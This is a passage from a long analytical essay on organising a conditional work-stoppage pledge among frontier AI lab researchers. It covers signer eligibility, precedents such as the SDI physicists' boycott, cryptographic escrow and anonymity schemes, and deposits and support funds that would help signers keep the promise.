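The May 2026 proposal would count signatures from any lab employee, including people who work only on safety and so have no capabilities work to stop. If 100 of the 400 researchers at each hypothetical lab work on safety and the minimum is 100 signers, the safety researchers could trigger the pledge by themselves without slowing capabilities research.

Leaving safety staff out would also be a loss, since both of the colleagues who publicly backed Coxon lead safety teams. An organiser could invite safety staff to sign a supporting statement and publish their number separately. If the pledged action is resignation, it would be fairer to count them with everyone else, because they would give up as much. But the labs would then lose the people whom Scott Alexander most wants to keep there. Job titles won't always show who belongs in which group, because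 the same training method can make a model both safer and easier to sell. The organiser might do better to define the groups by listing projects.

A team leader who walks out may delay more work than anyone they manage. But researchers may find it hard to refuse when their own manager asks them to sign, and a signer may not want any manager to see how many people on a team have joined. A pledge could let managers sign without counting them toward the threshold, and ask them not to recruit anyone who reports to them. Senior executives don't need a pledge, since they can order the work to stop.

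Contractors complicate any threshold based on a share of staff. Two hundred signatures are half of a pool of 400, but only 40 per cent if 100 contractors are added. The company could also change the result by hiring or dismissing contractors. Excluding all contractors would be simple, but it would miss those who do the same work as permanent staff. An organiser could include contractors who have worked on model development for, say, six months before a fixed date.

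### Chinese labs

Some Western researchers might refuse to sign a pledge that let Chinese labs carry on, while others might see no point in signing one that depended on staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek. A two-stage pledge could accommodate both groups. Staff at the Western labs would stop for a short period once those labs reached their minimum numbers of signers, and for longer only if the Chinese labs reached theirs.

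The first stage would have to be shorter than the Western labs' lead. The commenter who estimated how far the leaders were ahead of Meta and xAI had no score for DeepSeek's latest model, so that estimate isn't enough to set the stage's length. The organiser would also have to decide in advance whether to treat a missing Chinese signature as a sign that the researcher disagreed or that signing was too dangerous, because the count would be the same in both cases.

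### When signers change employer

Under the May 2026 proposal, people who leave a lab should revoke their pledge. If a lab had exactly the required 100 signers, one departure would therefore stop the whole walkout, even if the person who left had moved to another lab on the list and was still willing to act.

The organiser could instead count the signature under the signer's new employer. A total pooled across labs then stays the same, although the old lab's count still falls to 99. Moves between labs are common enough to plan for, and Coxon had gone from OpenAI to Anthropic.

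People who leave the industry have no lab work left to withhold, so they shouldn't count towards a stoppage. If the pledge is to resign, there is a good case for counting people who have already resigned in protest, since they have done what the other signers promised to do. There is also a case for counting signers whom the company dismisses, because otherwise it could defeat the pledge by firing one or two people it suspected. Once the threshold has been met, later job moves shouldn't cancel the walkout, or the pledge could repeatedly take effect and lapse while signers were handing in their notice.

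### The physicists' Star Wars pledge

In the 1980s, thousands of US scientists promised to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), President Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Physics Today reported that David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began circulating their petition in June 1985. Signers pledged to "neither solicit nor accept SDI funds". John Kogut and Michael Weissman started a similar petition at the University of Illinois, and the two petitions later merged.

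The promise took effect as soon as someone signed, so it had no threshold, but its organisers' figures show how counting signatures by department works in practice. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, according to Physics Today. That figure is more informative than a national total because it shows that most of the department had signed.

*A Commendable Stand* (Harvard Crimson, October 1985) reported that the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses. A majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, and a third had signed at Harvard. If the pledge had bound nobody until every campus had a majority, the boycott would not have begun. If it had bound each department once most of its own members had signed, the boycott would have begun at 12 campuses.

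The number of signers kept growing. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported 3,700 faculty and 2,800 graduate student signers by 13 May 1986, with majorities in 59 physics departments. The organisers decided what counted as a physics "research department". The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'* reported that nearly 7,000 people had signed by that autumn, including almost 60 per cent of the combined faculty of 20 top-ranked physics departments. In Britain, Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* reported 545 signers among 1,051 scientists in at least 30 departments.

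Physics departments were a convenient pool of signers but not necessarily the right one. Cornell's director of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of faculty members had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Simon Worden, an SDI official, argued that only a small percentage of people in technical and engineering fields had signed, and that very little of the programme's research was basic science. He had an obvious interest in playing down the boycott, but if he was right about the research, most physicists could have refused the money without depriving the programme of much it needed. Even at Cornell, SDI later paid for an electrical engineer's work on growing semiconductor crystals, according to Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*. An AI pledge would have the same problem if hundreds of researchers signed but the engineers who run the large training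 jobs did not.

The leading departments may not have represented physicists in general either. In a survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, respondents opposed deploying SDI by 62 per cent to 23 per cent but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 per cent to 21 per cent. Someone can support research and still decline to do it, so the survey doesn't contradict the pledge. But it suggests that an organiser who publishes figures only for the most sympathetic departments, or labs, can mislead people about what a profession thinks.

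Counting in small groups can also put pressure on people who haven't signed. When 53 of 73 colleagues have signed a public petition, everyone can work out who the other 20 are. Ruina had deep concerns about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about pressuring colleagues. A secret pledge would mostly avoid this pressure, unless its organizers published counts for very small teams.

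The organisers didn't ask everyone to sign the same promise. Professors could turn down SDI money and keep their jobs, although some expected to lose research funding. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories usually had little control over where their funding came from, and for some of them the pledge might have meant promising to resign. A separate group therefore wrote a letter for laboratory staff, who were in much the same position as frontier lab researchers are now. The letter asked Congress to limit the programme and didn't commit the signers to any action. By October 1986 it had more than 2,000 signatures from current and former staff.

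## Checking signers while keeping their names secret

An organiser has to check that every signer works at a frontier lab, or a few hundred strangers could trigger the walkout. The organiser also has to keep employers from learning who has signed until enough people have. These aims conflict because the easiest proofs of employment, such as a staff badge or a message from a work address, also identify the signer.

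A pledge needs to collect signers' real names and store them securely. Cashman (2026) points out in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* that a survey or secret ballot can measure hidden support but doesn't assemble a group of people willing to stand behind a statement in public.

### Giving the names to an escrow agent

The simplest arrangement is an escrow agent, a trusted outsider who holds the names and releases them only on agreed terms. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed this for sexual harassment complaints. A victim would deposit a complaint, and the agent would forward it only after receiving a set number of complaints about the same person. The first person to accuse someone openly often faces the counterattack alone. Escrow avoids this by releasing the complaints together, and a victim doesn't know whether hers is the first or the one that releases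 the others.

Ayres and Unkovic also saw the drawback that some complaints would never be matched, including some from people who would otherwise have complained openly. They therefore wanted depositors to remain free to go public at any time.

Callisto, a US nonprofit, runs a system of this kind for survivors of sexual assault and harassment. According to Callisto, anyone at a US college with an active .edu email address can open an account. A user enters the state where the incident happened, their own contact details and something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a phone number or social media handle. If a second user identifies the same person, a lawyer reviews the match and contacts each user separately.

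*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reported that 13 universities with more than 100,000 students had adopted Callisto. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to four. People who look up a reporting website are probably already more inclined to report, so Callisto's escrow probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

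Callisto needs only two matching entries, and it sends them to a lawyer. A pledge might need 1,000 signatures and would publish them, so a mistake would be much harder to contain.

Lab employees have already trusted organisers to verify them and keep their names secret. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI began signing "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter against using their models for mass surveillance and unsupervised killing. It asked the two companies' leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signers on 27 February, and Fortune (2026) nearly 900 by 10 March. When there were about 450, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that roughly half had signed publicly and the rest anonymously.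 All were verified as current employees.

So a couple of hundred lab employees were willing to prove where they worked in order to sign anonymously. Whoever checked them could presumably have named them. But they had promised no action, and if their names had leaked, their employers would have learned only that they held an opinion many colleagues had already signed in public. Leaked names from a pledge would be more serious, because a lab would learn which of its researchers were prepared to stop work.

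Cashman's model gives some idea of how much trust that requires. He assumes that people value speaking out but suffer from being named, and suffer less when more people are named with them. In one example, a fifth of the group will take part regardless, and the agent publishes the names once 70 per cent have signed. People join an open letter if they value speaking out at 0.40 or more, on a scale where the harm of being named alone is 1. With a secret list, they join at 0.31 or more, even after allowing for the trouble of signing up.

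Cashman also gives a formula for the risk that the agent is a fake who passes every name to the other side. With the illustrative numbers from that example, the secret list attracts more people than the open letter only if they are over 96 per cent sure that the agent is genuine. Such a high threshold makes sense because an honest agent keeps signers from being named in a small group, while a dishonest one exposes them with few others.

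### Splitting the key among several trustees

An organiser can reduce how much signers must trust any one person by dividing the power to read the list among several people. One technique, Shamir secret sharing, splits a secret number into several shares, and a chosen number of those shares will recover it.

Suppose the secret is 5. The organiser wants any three of five trustees to be able to recover it, and any two to learn nothing. The organiser picks a curve that starts at the secret, such as f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x², where the 3 and the 2 are random. The calculation is done modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each trustee receives the value at one point on the curve:

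| Trustee (x) | 5 + 3x + 2x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 8 |
| 3 | 32 | 10 |
| 4 | 49 | 5 |
| 5 | 70 | 4 |

The organiser then destroys the original curve. Three points are enough to work out a curve of this type, so any three trustees can find where it starts. To find the secret, the first three trustees take three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third. That gives 30 − 24 + 10 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5. Other groups of three multiply their shares by different numbers but also get 5.

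If only the first two trustees cooperate, they know that the secret is 6 plus the third share. That share could be anything from 0 to 10, so the secret could be too. The fourth trustee's share happens to equal the secret, but the trustee cannot know this.

A signer can use the secret as a key to encrypt their name. In a toy version where the key is 5, the signer moves each letter forward five places, so LEE becomes QJJ, and anyone who knows the key can move the letters back. A real key is far too long to guess. Callisto's calculations use a 78-digit number in place of 11.

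In the toy version, every signer would know the key and could read everyone else's name. Real systems avoid this by using a pair of keys, one that locks and one that opens. The organiser publishes the locking key, signers use it to lock their names on their own computers, and the trustees hold shares of the opening key. In Cashman's design, the trustees create the keys together so that nobody holds the whole opening key. If 1,000 people sign, three trustees combine their shares and publish the names. If the deadline passes first, the trustees erase their shares and the organiser deletes the locked list.

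The mathematics in this arrangement doesn't enforce the threshold of 1,000 names. Three trustees could open a list of only 12, so signers have to trust that no three of them will. That is easier to believe than that a single agent will never leak the names. If each trustee independently has a 10 per cent chance of leaking a share, the chance that at least three of the five leak theirs is under 1 per cent. The chance that three lose their shares, which would lock a successful pledge permanently, can be kept equally low.

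The trustees' risks may not be independent, since one court could have power over all five. Arun and colleagues suggest spreading trustees across countries and institutions. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) doubted that ordinary people would trust such a group, because it is hard to say who is accountable when something goes wrong. They preferred a single independent organisation that can't read the entries itself.

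Callisto does this by encrypting each report so that it can be unlocked only after a second report names the same person. The user's software turns the perpetrator's identifier into a straight line and attaches one point on that line to the report. One point reveals nothing, but a second report about the same person supplies another point, and the key can be calculated from the two. A second layer of encryption ensures that only Callisto's lawyers can unlock the reports.

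A pledge can't simply copy Callisto's method. Callisto's lawyers don't know whom a lone report accuses, so they don't know which line to look for. But everyone who signs a pledge signs the same text, so the software would give them all the same line or curve, and an agent who signed once would have the key to every name.

### Proving employment without giving a name

The trustees can hide the list, but someone still has to check that the people on it are employees. The usual method is to send a code to a work email address, as Callisto does with .edu addresses. The website then has the address, and the employer's mail system has a record of the website's message. Cryptography can reduce the risk by separating the person who checks employment from the person who collects signatures.

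One method is a blind signature, which works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. A researcher seals a slip of paper inside and shows a staff badge to a registrar. The registrar signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip. The researcher later sends the slip to a separate collector, who recognises the registrar's signature and counts the slip. Because the registrar never saw the slip, the two can't tell whose it is even if they share their records.

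That would be enough for an anonymous count, but the names on a pledge eventually have to become public. Because the registrar never saw what was on the slip, a malicious signer could have written a colleague's name on it.

A zero-knowledge proof can close this gap. It convinces someone that a statement is true without showing them the evidence. Many companies' mail servers attach a digital signature to each message they send, and anyone can check it. If a lab's server does this, a researcher who once emailed a file from work to a personal account has a message signed by the lab's server. Software on the researcher's computer could prove that the message came from an address at the lab and that the locked name belongs to that address, without revealing the name or the address.

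Using an old work email as proof would send nothing new through the lab's systems. But the email proves only that someone worked there when they sent it. It doesn't show what their job was, and sales staff have work addresses too.

Cashman's design instead has a registrar check each eligible person and issue them a digital credential before any campaign begins. A signer's software later sends the collector the locked name, a zero-knowledge proof that the name matches a valid credential, and a serial number. A person's serial number stays the same throughout a campaign, so the collector can reject a second signature without knowing whose it is.

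If the software made each serial number by scrambling an email address using only a public formula, a lab could run its staff directory through the formula and look for matches. With 2,000 researchers, that would take a computer less than a second. Callisto faces the same danger with perpetrators' phone numbers, so its formula includes a secret key, split between two servers.

Registration could also expose likely signers. If 150 of a lab's 400 researchers registered with a service known only for pledges, the register would narrow the suspects to those 150. Arun and colleagues recommend registering long before there is anything to report, and suggest that a company could have all new employees do it. Rajan and colleagues reply that the registrar would still learn who was likely to use the service. No lab is likely to enrol its staff in a pledge system, so the best available way to hide signers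 might be to use a registrar that also checks AI researchers' credentials for other purposes.

Working versions of most of these parts exist. Cashman cites a 2024 prototype of a secret petition that accepts encrypted signatures from verified users and reveals them once enough people have signed. He also cites Coconut, a system that checks eligibility for electronic petitions. Arun and colleagues built a prototype of their escrow. But Cashman wrote that, as of October 2026, his full design still had to be built and audited.

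### How an employer could find the signers

A lab could identify a signer even if the system worked flawlessly, by adding false signers to the pledge. Suppose the agent publishes the names once 100 people have signed. If the lab adds 99 false signers, the first real researcher to sign brings the total to 100. The agent then publishes the list, and the researcher's name is the only one the lab didn't add.

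If a work email address is the only proof of employment, this attack is very easy, because the lab can create as many addresses as it likes. A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't help, since the false signers would have real lab addresses. The organiser would need evidence that the lab doesn't control, such as published papers or colleagues who can vouch for a signer. Requiring a minimum number of signers at every lab would also help, because one company can't easily create false staff at its rivals.

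The lab could instead ask 99 loyal employees to sign. Arun and colleagues call such false filings probes and consider every escrow vulnerable to them. Their main defence is that a probe also reveals the names of the people who filed it. That should deter someone who fears prosecution or disgrace, but loyal employees might be happy for their boss to see their names. Someone reviewing the list before publication might notice that nearly all the signers reported to the same vice-president. The trustees would have to unlock the names first, so signers would need to trust the reviewer as well.

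A smaller group of infiltrators could sign and then disown the pledge as soon as the names came out. Cashman suggests raising the threshold by the largest number of such infiltrators expected. If signers need 100 real colleagues to feel safe and up to 20 might be infiltrators, the agent should wait for 120 signatures.

A lab might not need any infiltrators if signers leave traces on its equipment. It could find the pledge's website in a work laptop's browsing history, or an invitation in the company chat. If an employee visits the website just after an argument about safety and a new locked record appears that minute, anyone who sees both can guess whose record it is. In the design by Arun and colleagues, trustees add dummy records at random times to hide the real ones.

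Hackers could steal the stored list, or a company could sue over the pledge and demand the names from whoever holds them. Rajan and colleagues explain that a subpoena may force an organisation to decrypt its records if its staff are able to, but an organisation without the key can hand over only unreadable text. Callisto therefore gives its keys to outside lawyers. It expects attorney-client privilege to protect what they read, because users send their reports to get legal advice.

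That protection might not extend to a pledge. A researcher who promises to stop work isn't asking a lawyer for advice, and a court might decide that appointing lawyers as trustees doesn't change this. Placing trustees in several countries would make the names harder to obtain through one court, but an organiser would need legal advice for each country.

The collector also has to delete the record of any signer who withdraws, without knowing whose it is. Callisto gives each user a key made of random words to write down, which lets them change their entry later. A pledge could use the same method for withdrawals, though a signer who lost the words might be unable to withdraw, and old copies could survive in backups. Public blockchains are a poor place for the names because nobody can delete anything from them. A thief who obtained the decryption key years later could still read the name of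 someone who had withdrawn, or the names on a pledge that failed.

### Whether to show the count

The tallies in the May 2026 proposal would give employers more clues about who signed, even with the labs' names hidden. If "Org. A" gained 40 signatures in the week after a scandal at one lab, most people could guess which lab it was. Withdrawals would reveal more, because people are meant to revoke their pledge when they leave a lab. If the count fell by one on the day a researcher resigned, the employer could infer that the researcher had signed.

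Cashman distinguishes two kinds of secrecy. Failure privacy means nobody learns the signers' names if the pledge falls short. Attempt privacy means the employer doesn't learn that anyone attempted a pledge. His main model assumes both, so an employer would see no count of signers and no announcement of failure.

"We Will Not Be Divided" had almost the opposite aim. The letter, quoted in Reece (2026), accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and argued that this works only "if none of us know where the others stand". A growing public total was part of the letter's purpose, as it is in the May 2026 proposal.

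An organiser can choose something in between:

| What outsiders see | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A live count for each lab | Signers can see whether rival labs are joining | Small changes can identify people |
| One total, rounded to the nearest 50 and updated monthly | People can see progress, but single signatures are hard to spot | A low total may discourage others |
| An announcement at the halfway point | There is no embarrassing early count | A long silence looks like failure |
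| Nothing unless the pledge succeeds | Employers learn the least | Signers can't tell whether the effort is alive |

Full attempt privacy is probably unachievable for a pledge that needs 1,000 of 2,000 researchers, because somebody invited to sign will tell a manager. It is more realistic for 20 people on one team who already trust one another. For the larger pledge, publishing the rounded monthly total seems the best compromise. This would hide most individual decisions and make it harder for people to wait until the pledge was one signature short, as some students did in the crowdfunding experiments.

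Signers also need to know that the count is accurate. An organiser could inflate a public total to attract people, or leave out signatures to stop a pledge from succeeding. In Cashman's design, each signer gets a receipt and can complain privately to an independent auditor if the collector has left their record out. To catch an inflated total, the auditor would also have to check that every record counted came with a valid proof of employment. US labour officials check union cards in a similar way, comparing them with a staff list without telling the employer who signed.

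### What Spartacus offered

Jordan Braunstein, a former start-up product manager, has spent several years building Spartacus.app, a general platform for conditional commitments. He and a developer received $34,000 in grants in February 2024 and launched a basic version that June. According to his description on Manifund, a charitable fundraising site, people make provisional commitments with their identities hidden. Everyone can see how many have joined, and the site reveals their identities if the campaign reaches its goal.

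In his sample campaign, a fictional engineer at a large AI company thinks its next release has dangerous features, and uses the site to find colleagues who will demand a halt and an ethical review. The campaign asks them to join a group chat. Braunstein told a commenter that first requests should be small, which is sensible for a new platform, but willingness to join a chat is weak evidence of whether people would use the site to promise a walkout.

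The platform offered or planned identity checks, invitation codes, restrictions by email domain and encryption of personal details. People who tried an early prototype told Braunstein that they wouldn't trust a system whose administrator could see who had joined before a campaign succeeded. When a commenter recommended zero-knowledge cryptography, Braunstein replied that, as far as he knew, neither he nor his developer had the expertise. He also didn't want to commit to one security design before learning what users needed. Lab employees would probably need their names hidden from the administrator from the start.

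Accounts of the platform's results differ. An April 2026 notice on Scott Alexander's blog, preserved in Scene Wiki's *Spartacus.app*, advertised for a developer and mentioned "successful pilots involving unions and AI safety organizations". In an update on Manifund that spring, Braunstein wrote that some engagements had shown promise but that his small grassroots pilots had "rarely met a success threshold or measurable impact". His account deserves more weight because he was asking for money at the time and had good reason to sound successful.

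He had lost one developer early in 2025, and the replacement disappeared in January 2026 without handing over the work. Unions and nonprofits had liked his demonstrations but didn't want to be the first to rely on an unknown platform. By the spring he had two new collaborators, money for eight to ten weeks and a plan to focus on AI safety. Nine organisations had signed non-binding letters saying they would try the platform if he found funding. They included a New York group interested in AI safety pledges and a union local at Columbia University, but no group of frontier lab employees.

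Braunstein thought finding the right use for the platform was harder than building it. The most valuable campaigns depended on brief opportunities that outsiders couldn't predict, and he hoped people inside an organisation would come to him when one arose. At a frontier lab, that might be the week after a resignation like Jacob Coxon's. An organiser who began designing and auditing a secure system that week would almost certainly finish too late.

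## Making signers keep the promise: deposits, reputation and support

A pledge can reach its threshold and still come to nothing if signers start to doubt one another when the time comes to act.

Suppose 500 researchers at the five invented labs have signed a pledge to resign together. Fifty of them never intended to go. Another 150 would resign only if at least 480 people did, so they stay too once they suspect that some colleagues are bluffing. The remaining 300 would resign only if at least 400 people did, so nobody resigns, even though only a tenth of the signers were insincere.

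An organiser can make it costlier to back out, with deposits or publicity, or cheaper to act, with money, lawyers and job offers.

### Deposits

Signers could hand over money when they sign and get it back when they act. *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) sets out the theory for groups with no authority to punish members. If every member pays a deposit, those who then contribute an agreed share get theirs back. If anyone refuses to pay, all deposits are returned and members are free to choose whether to contribute. Selfish members will contribute as long as losing the deposit would be worse for them than contributing.

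Suppose each of the 500 signers lodges $20,000, making a pot of $10 million, and those who resign share whatever the others forfeit. If 200 back out, they forfeit $4 million, and the other 300 get about $13,333 each on top of their own deposits. But suppose also that resigning costs each of them $400,000 in unvested shares. The deposit then covers only 5 per cent of the cost of acting:

| Signers who resign | Total forfeited by the rest | Share for each person who resigns | Share plus own deposit | Part of the $400,000 covered |
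|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | 5% |
| 400 | $2 million | $5,000 | $25,000 | 6% |
| 300 | $4 million | $13,333 | $33,333 | 8% |
| 100 | $8 million | $80,000 | $100,000 | 25% |
| 25 | $9.5 million | $380,000 | $400,000 | 100% |

Sharing the forfeited deposits among those who resign protects people whose colleagues back out. If only 25 resign, each loses $20,000 overall, the same as someone who backs out, although such a small walkout would achieve little. The drawback is that everyone who resigns profits when a colleague doesn't. Giving the forfeited money to charity would avoid that but also remove the protection.

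A larger deposit would give signers a stronger reason to keep the promise, but few could raise $400,000. The same sum would also matter much more to some signers than to others. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that pay packages for the most elite researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. The labs could also remove the deposit's effect by promising to reimburse anyone who stayed. Covering all 500 deposits would cost the labs $10 million in total, probably much less than replacing 500 researchers.

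A small deposit may still help by persuading signers that the others are serious. *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) found that deposits helped groups cooperate in laboratory games even when the deposits were too small to make cheating unprofitable. It may also matter who sets the amount. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-Deterrent* (Feld and Tyran, 2005) reports an experiment in which mild penalties imposed from outside didn't get people to contribute, but similar penalties worked much better when the group had voted for them. Voting for the penalty led people to expect cooperation, and they tended to comply when they expected many others to. An organiser could therefore let signers vote on the deposit.

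Deposits look less promising for a pledge that needs only some of the eligible people to sign. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, found that deposits produced almost the best possible outcome when everyone had to join, but were far less effective and sometimes made things worse when only some had to. McEvoy (2008) tested coalitions whose members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. Many members broke their commitments, and groups provided less of the shared good overall. Groups did significantly better when the coalition could form only if everyone joined. Deposits may therefore work better for a team of 12 who must all sign than for a pledge that needs 500 signers from a pool of 2,000.

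In a stoppage, signers also have to keep their promise week after week. If they expect colleagues to return to work in the final week, they have less reason to hold out the week before, and the doubt can spread back to the start. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, show in theory that players can prevent this unravelling by voluntarily placing a deposit with a neutral intermediary in each period. The intermediary returns the money at the end, unless the player has broken the agreement. This replaces the need to trust other players with a need to trust the intermediary to follow a refund rule fixed before play begins.

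For an AI pledge, the intermediary would also have to check who had kept their word, which is fairly easy for a resignation but hard for a claimed refusal to do capabilities work. A $20,000 transfer would also leave a bank record, making it harder to keep the signer's name secret.

### The evidence from smokers

The best evidence on staking one's own money comes from people trying to quit smoking. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered smokers a savings account. Customers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test. The bank returned the full amount without interest if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

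Only 83 of the 781 smokers who received the offer (11 per cent) accepted it. They staked about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Still, in surprise tests after a year, when nobody had money at risk any more, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who hadn't, an increase of more than a third. The paper discloses that Karlan was president of a company offering commitment contracts online, but the bank assigned the offers at random and checked the results with tests.

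Most people who signed up still lost their money. At six months, 54 of the 83 had failed, although 74 per cent of them had said beforehand that they would quit within that time. So people can sign in good faith and put up their own money, yet still break their promise. Those who failed had mostly stopped paying in by the halfway point. Collecting a deposit in instalments would therefore give an organiser an early warning of who was wavering, but those signers would have less money at stake.

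Halpern, French and colleagues, in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, compared deposits with rewards among employees of CVS Caremark, a US pharmacy company, and their friends and relatives. Some could earn about $800 for quitting. Others had to put down $150, which they would get back along with about $650 if they quit. Ninety per cent accepted the rewards, but only 13.7 per cent accepted the deposits. Because so few took part, the deposit schemes did worse overall:

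| Offer | Share who accepted | Share of everyone offered who stayed off cigarettes for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 90.0% | 15.7% |
| Deposits plus rewards | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| Usual help only | – | 6.0% |

Among people who would have accepted either deposits or rewards, deposits raised the success rate by an estimated 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did, with a plausible range of 3 to 23. In one deposit scheme, groups of six pooled their money and those who quit smoking divided the pot. It did about as well as the scheme that refunded only each person's own deposit, so the prospect of collecting other people's forfeits doesn't seem to have added much.

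If a deposit cut sign-ups to an AI pledge as sharply as it did in this trial, a pledge that would have attracted 1,000 people without a deposit would attract about 152. Even if all 152 kept their promise, the pledge without a deposit would get more people to act as long as more than 15.2 per cent of its signers followed through. Researchers can better afford to have money tied up than smokers can. But $20,000 is much more than $150, and most smokers want to quit, whereas many researchers like their jobs.

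A deposit would make the count of signatures more believable, since few people would put down $20,000 just to express an opinion. It would also reduce the number of sign-ups. An organiser who needs 20 reliable people might accept that, but one who needs 1,000 probably couldn't.

### Reputation

Publishing the signers' names once the pledge takes effect lets friends and colleagues notice who backs out. Peter John tested a much gentler version of this in Manchester, where 12,000 households received letters asking them to donate books to school libraries in South Africa. Among households whose letter didn't mention a pledge, 7.3 per cent donated. When the letter also asked people to pledge a book, 8.2 per cent donated, a difference that could easily be chance. When the letter asked for a pledge and said that local libraries and other collection points would display donors' names, 8.9 per cent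 donated, significantly more than in the first group.

The effect was small even though giving a book is easy. The organisers published the names of people who gave, not of those who pledged but didn't give. Someone organising a pledge at an AI lab could likewise list the signers who had resigned. This might be kinder than listing those who hadn't, but anyone who also had the full list of signers could work out who they were.

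Once the names are published, the employer knows who signed, so even a signer who stays at the lab has already taken on part of the risk. That may make the promise easier to keep. But a manager could offer to overlook the pledge if the signer publicly withdrew, and publication would then make withdrawing more tempting.

People can also hold a named signer to a promise many years later. In August 2026, Turner added a note to his essay on leaving Google DeepMind, saying that Jeff Dean had since left Google, "honoring his pledge" of 2018. He conceded that no public information linked Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. Observers may credit someone who left for other reasons with keeping a promise, or blame someone who stayed for good reasons. An organiser could reduce this confusion by asking signers to say why they are leaving.

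Pressure from a few friends may work better than pressure from strangers. Some applicants to the 1964 Freedom Summer project, which took volunteers to Mississippi for dangerous civil rights work, never turned up. Those who went had stronger and more extensive ties to other participants, belonged to more organisations and had more experience of activism. Friendship may not fully explain who turned up, since committed activists tend to know one another. An organiser could still invite signers in groups of five to ten who already trust each other, so that nobody could back out unnoticed, but one informer could then expose the whole group.

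Signers could also build trust by starting with an action that risks little. They might first publish a statement, then stop work for a day, then a week, and only later three months. In laboratory games where a joint project succeeds only if everyone contributes, groups handle high stakes best when the stakes have risen slowly. Groups that jump straight from low stakes to high ones, as signers would if they followed a one-day stoppage with mass resignation, do noticeably worse.

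Each stage also shows the organiser how many signers keep their promise. If 500 sign but only 350 stop work for the day, the organiser can count those 350 towards the next threshold and drop the rest. The employer also learns from each stage, and has time to promote, transfer or dismiss people before the most demanding stage begins.

If the pledge is to resign, signers could instead write their resignation letters in advance and leave them with the escrow agent, who would deliver them all at once when the pledge took effect. A signer who did nothing would then resign by default. Signers could still back out by telling their employer the letter was a mistake, and many employers would gladly accept that, but it would take more nerve than never sending a letter.

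### Hardship funds, lawyers and jobs

Once a pledge has taken effect, a $20,000 grant to everyone who acts gives signers the same incentive as a $20,000 deposit, because either way a signer ends up $20,000 better off by acting than by backing out. A deposit discourages people from signing, while a grant encourages them, but someone has to pay for the grants. If all 500 signers act, the grants cost $10 million, whereas the organiser only has to return the deposits.

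A fund can do more for a stoppage than for a resignation. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* notes that some researchers may not have the savings to go without pay throughout a walkout. If 100 of the 500 signers need help and each loses $30,000 in pay over three months, a hardship fund needs $3 million. If all 500 resigned instead, replacing $400,000 in shares for each of them would take $200 million. Unlike failure bonuses, hardship grants cost nothing if too few people sign.

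Before signing, people would need to see that the support money was already set aside, because a donor could lose interest or come under pressure from the labs. An independent trustee could hold the money and publish the rules for claiming it. Claims should open only after the signers' names are public, because an earlier list of applicants would be another list of signers that someone could leak.

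Legal help matters most to people the company singles out. Curi reported that on 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. The three said their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, 2026). Twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI's chief executive to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026).

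Signers might need money for lawyers as well as a letter from politicians. A company that wanted to punish a signer would probably give some other reason, and the signer might need months of legal work to contest it. If 20 of the 500 signers each needed $100,000 of help, the bill would be $2 million, or $4,000 per signer. Nobody knows beforehand who the 20 will be, so it makes sense to share the cost. Lawyers could also advise everyone before the walkout on what they may say and which documents they must leave behind, which might prevent some disputes.

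Job offers make it easier to resign, but they can defeat the pledge's purpose if the new job involves the same work. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023 made their threat to leave easier to carry out, but they would have gone on building AI at another company. Universities and safety organisations could offer work that fits the pledge, though they could rarely match the pay. For researchers on H-1B visas, even a modest job with a sponsor may be worth more than a cash grant. The employer would need to prepare the paperwork before the walkout, since 500 people looking for sponsors at once could overwhelm a few small organisations.

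### What a court would enforce

A court would be very unlikely to order anyone to resign. Under section 367 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, courts don't force people to perform personal services, and they would presumably be just as reluctant to force someone out of a job. Other signers could sue for damages instead, but they would struggle to show what one person's change of mind had cost them.

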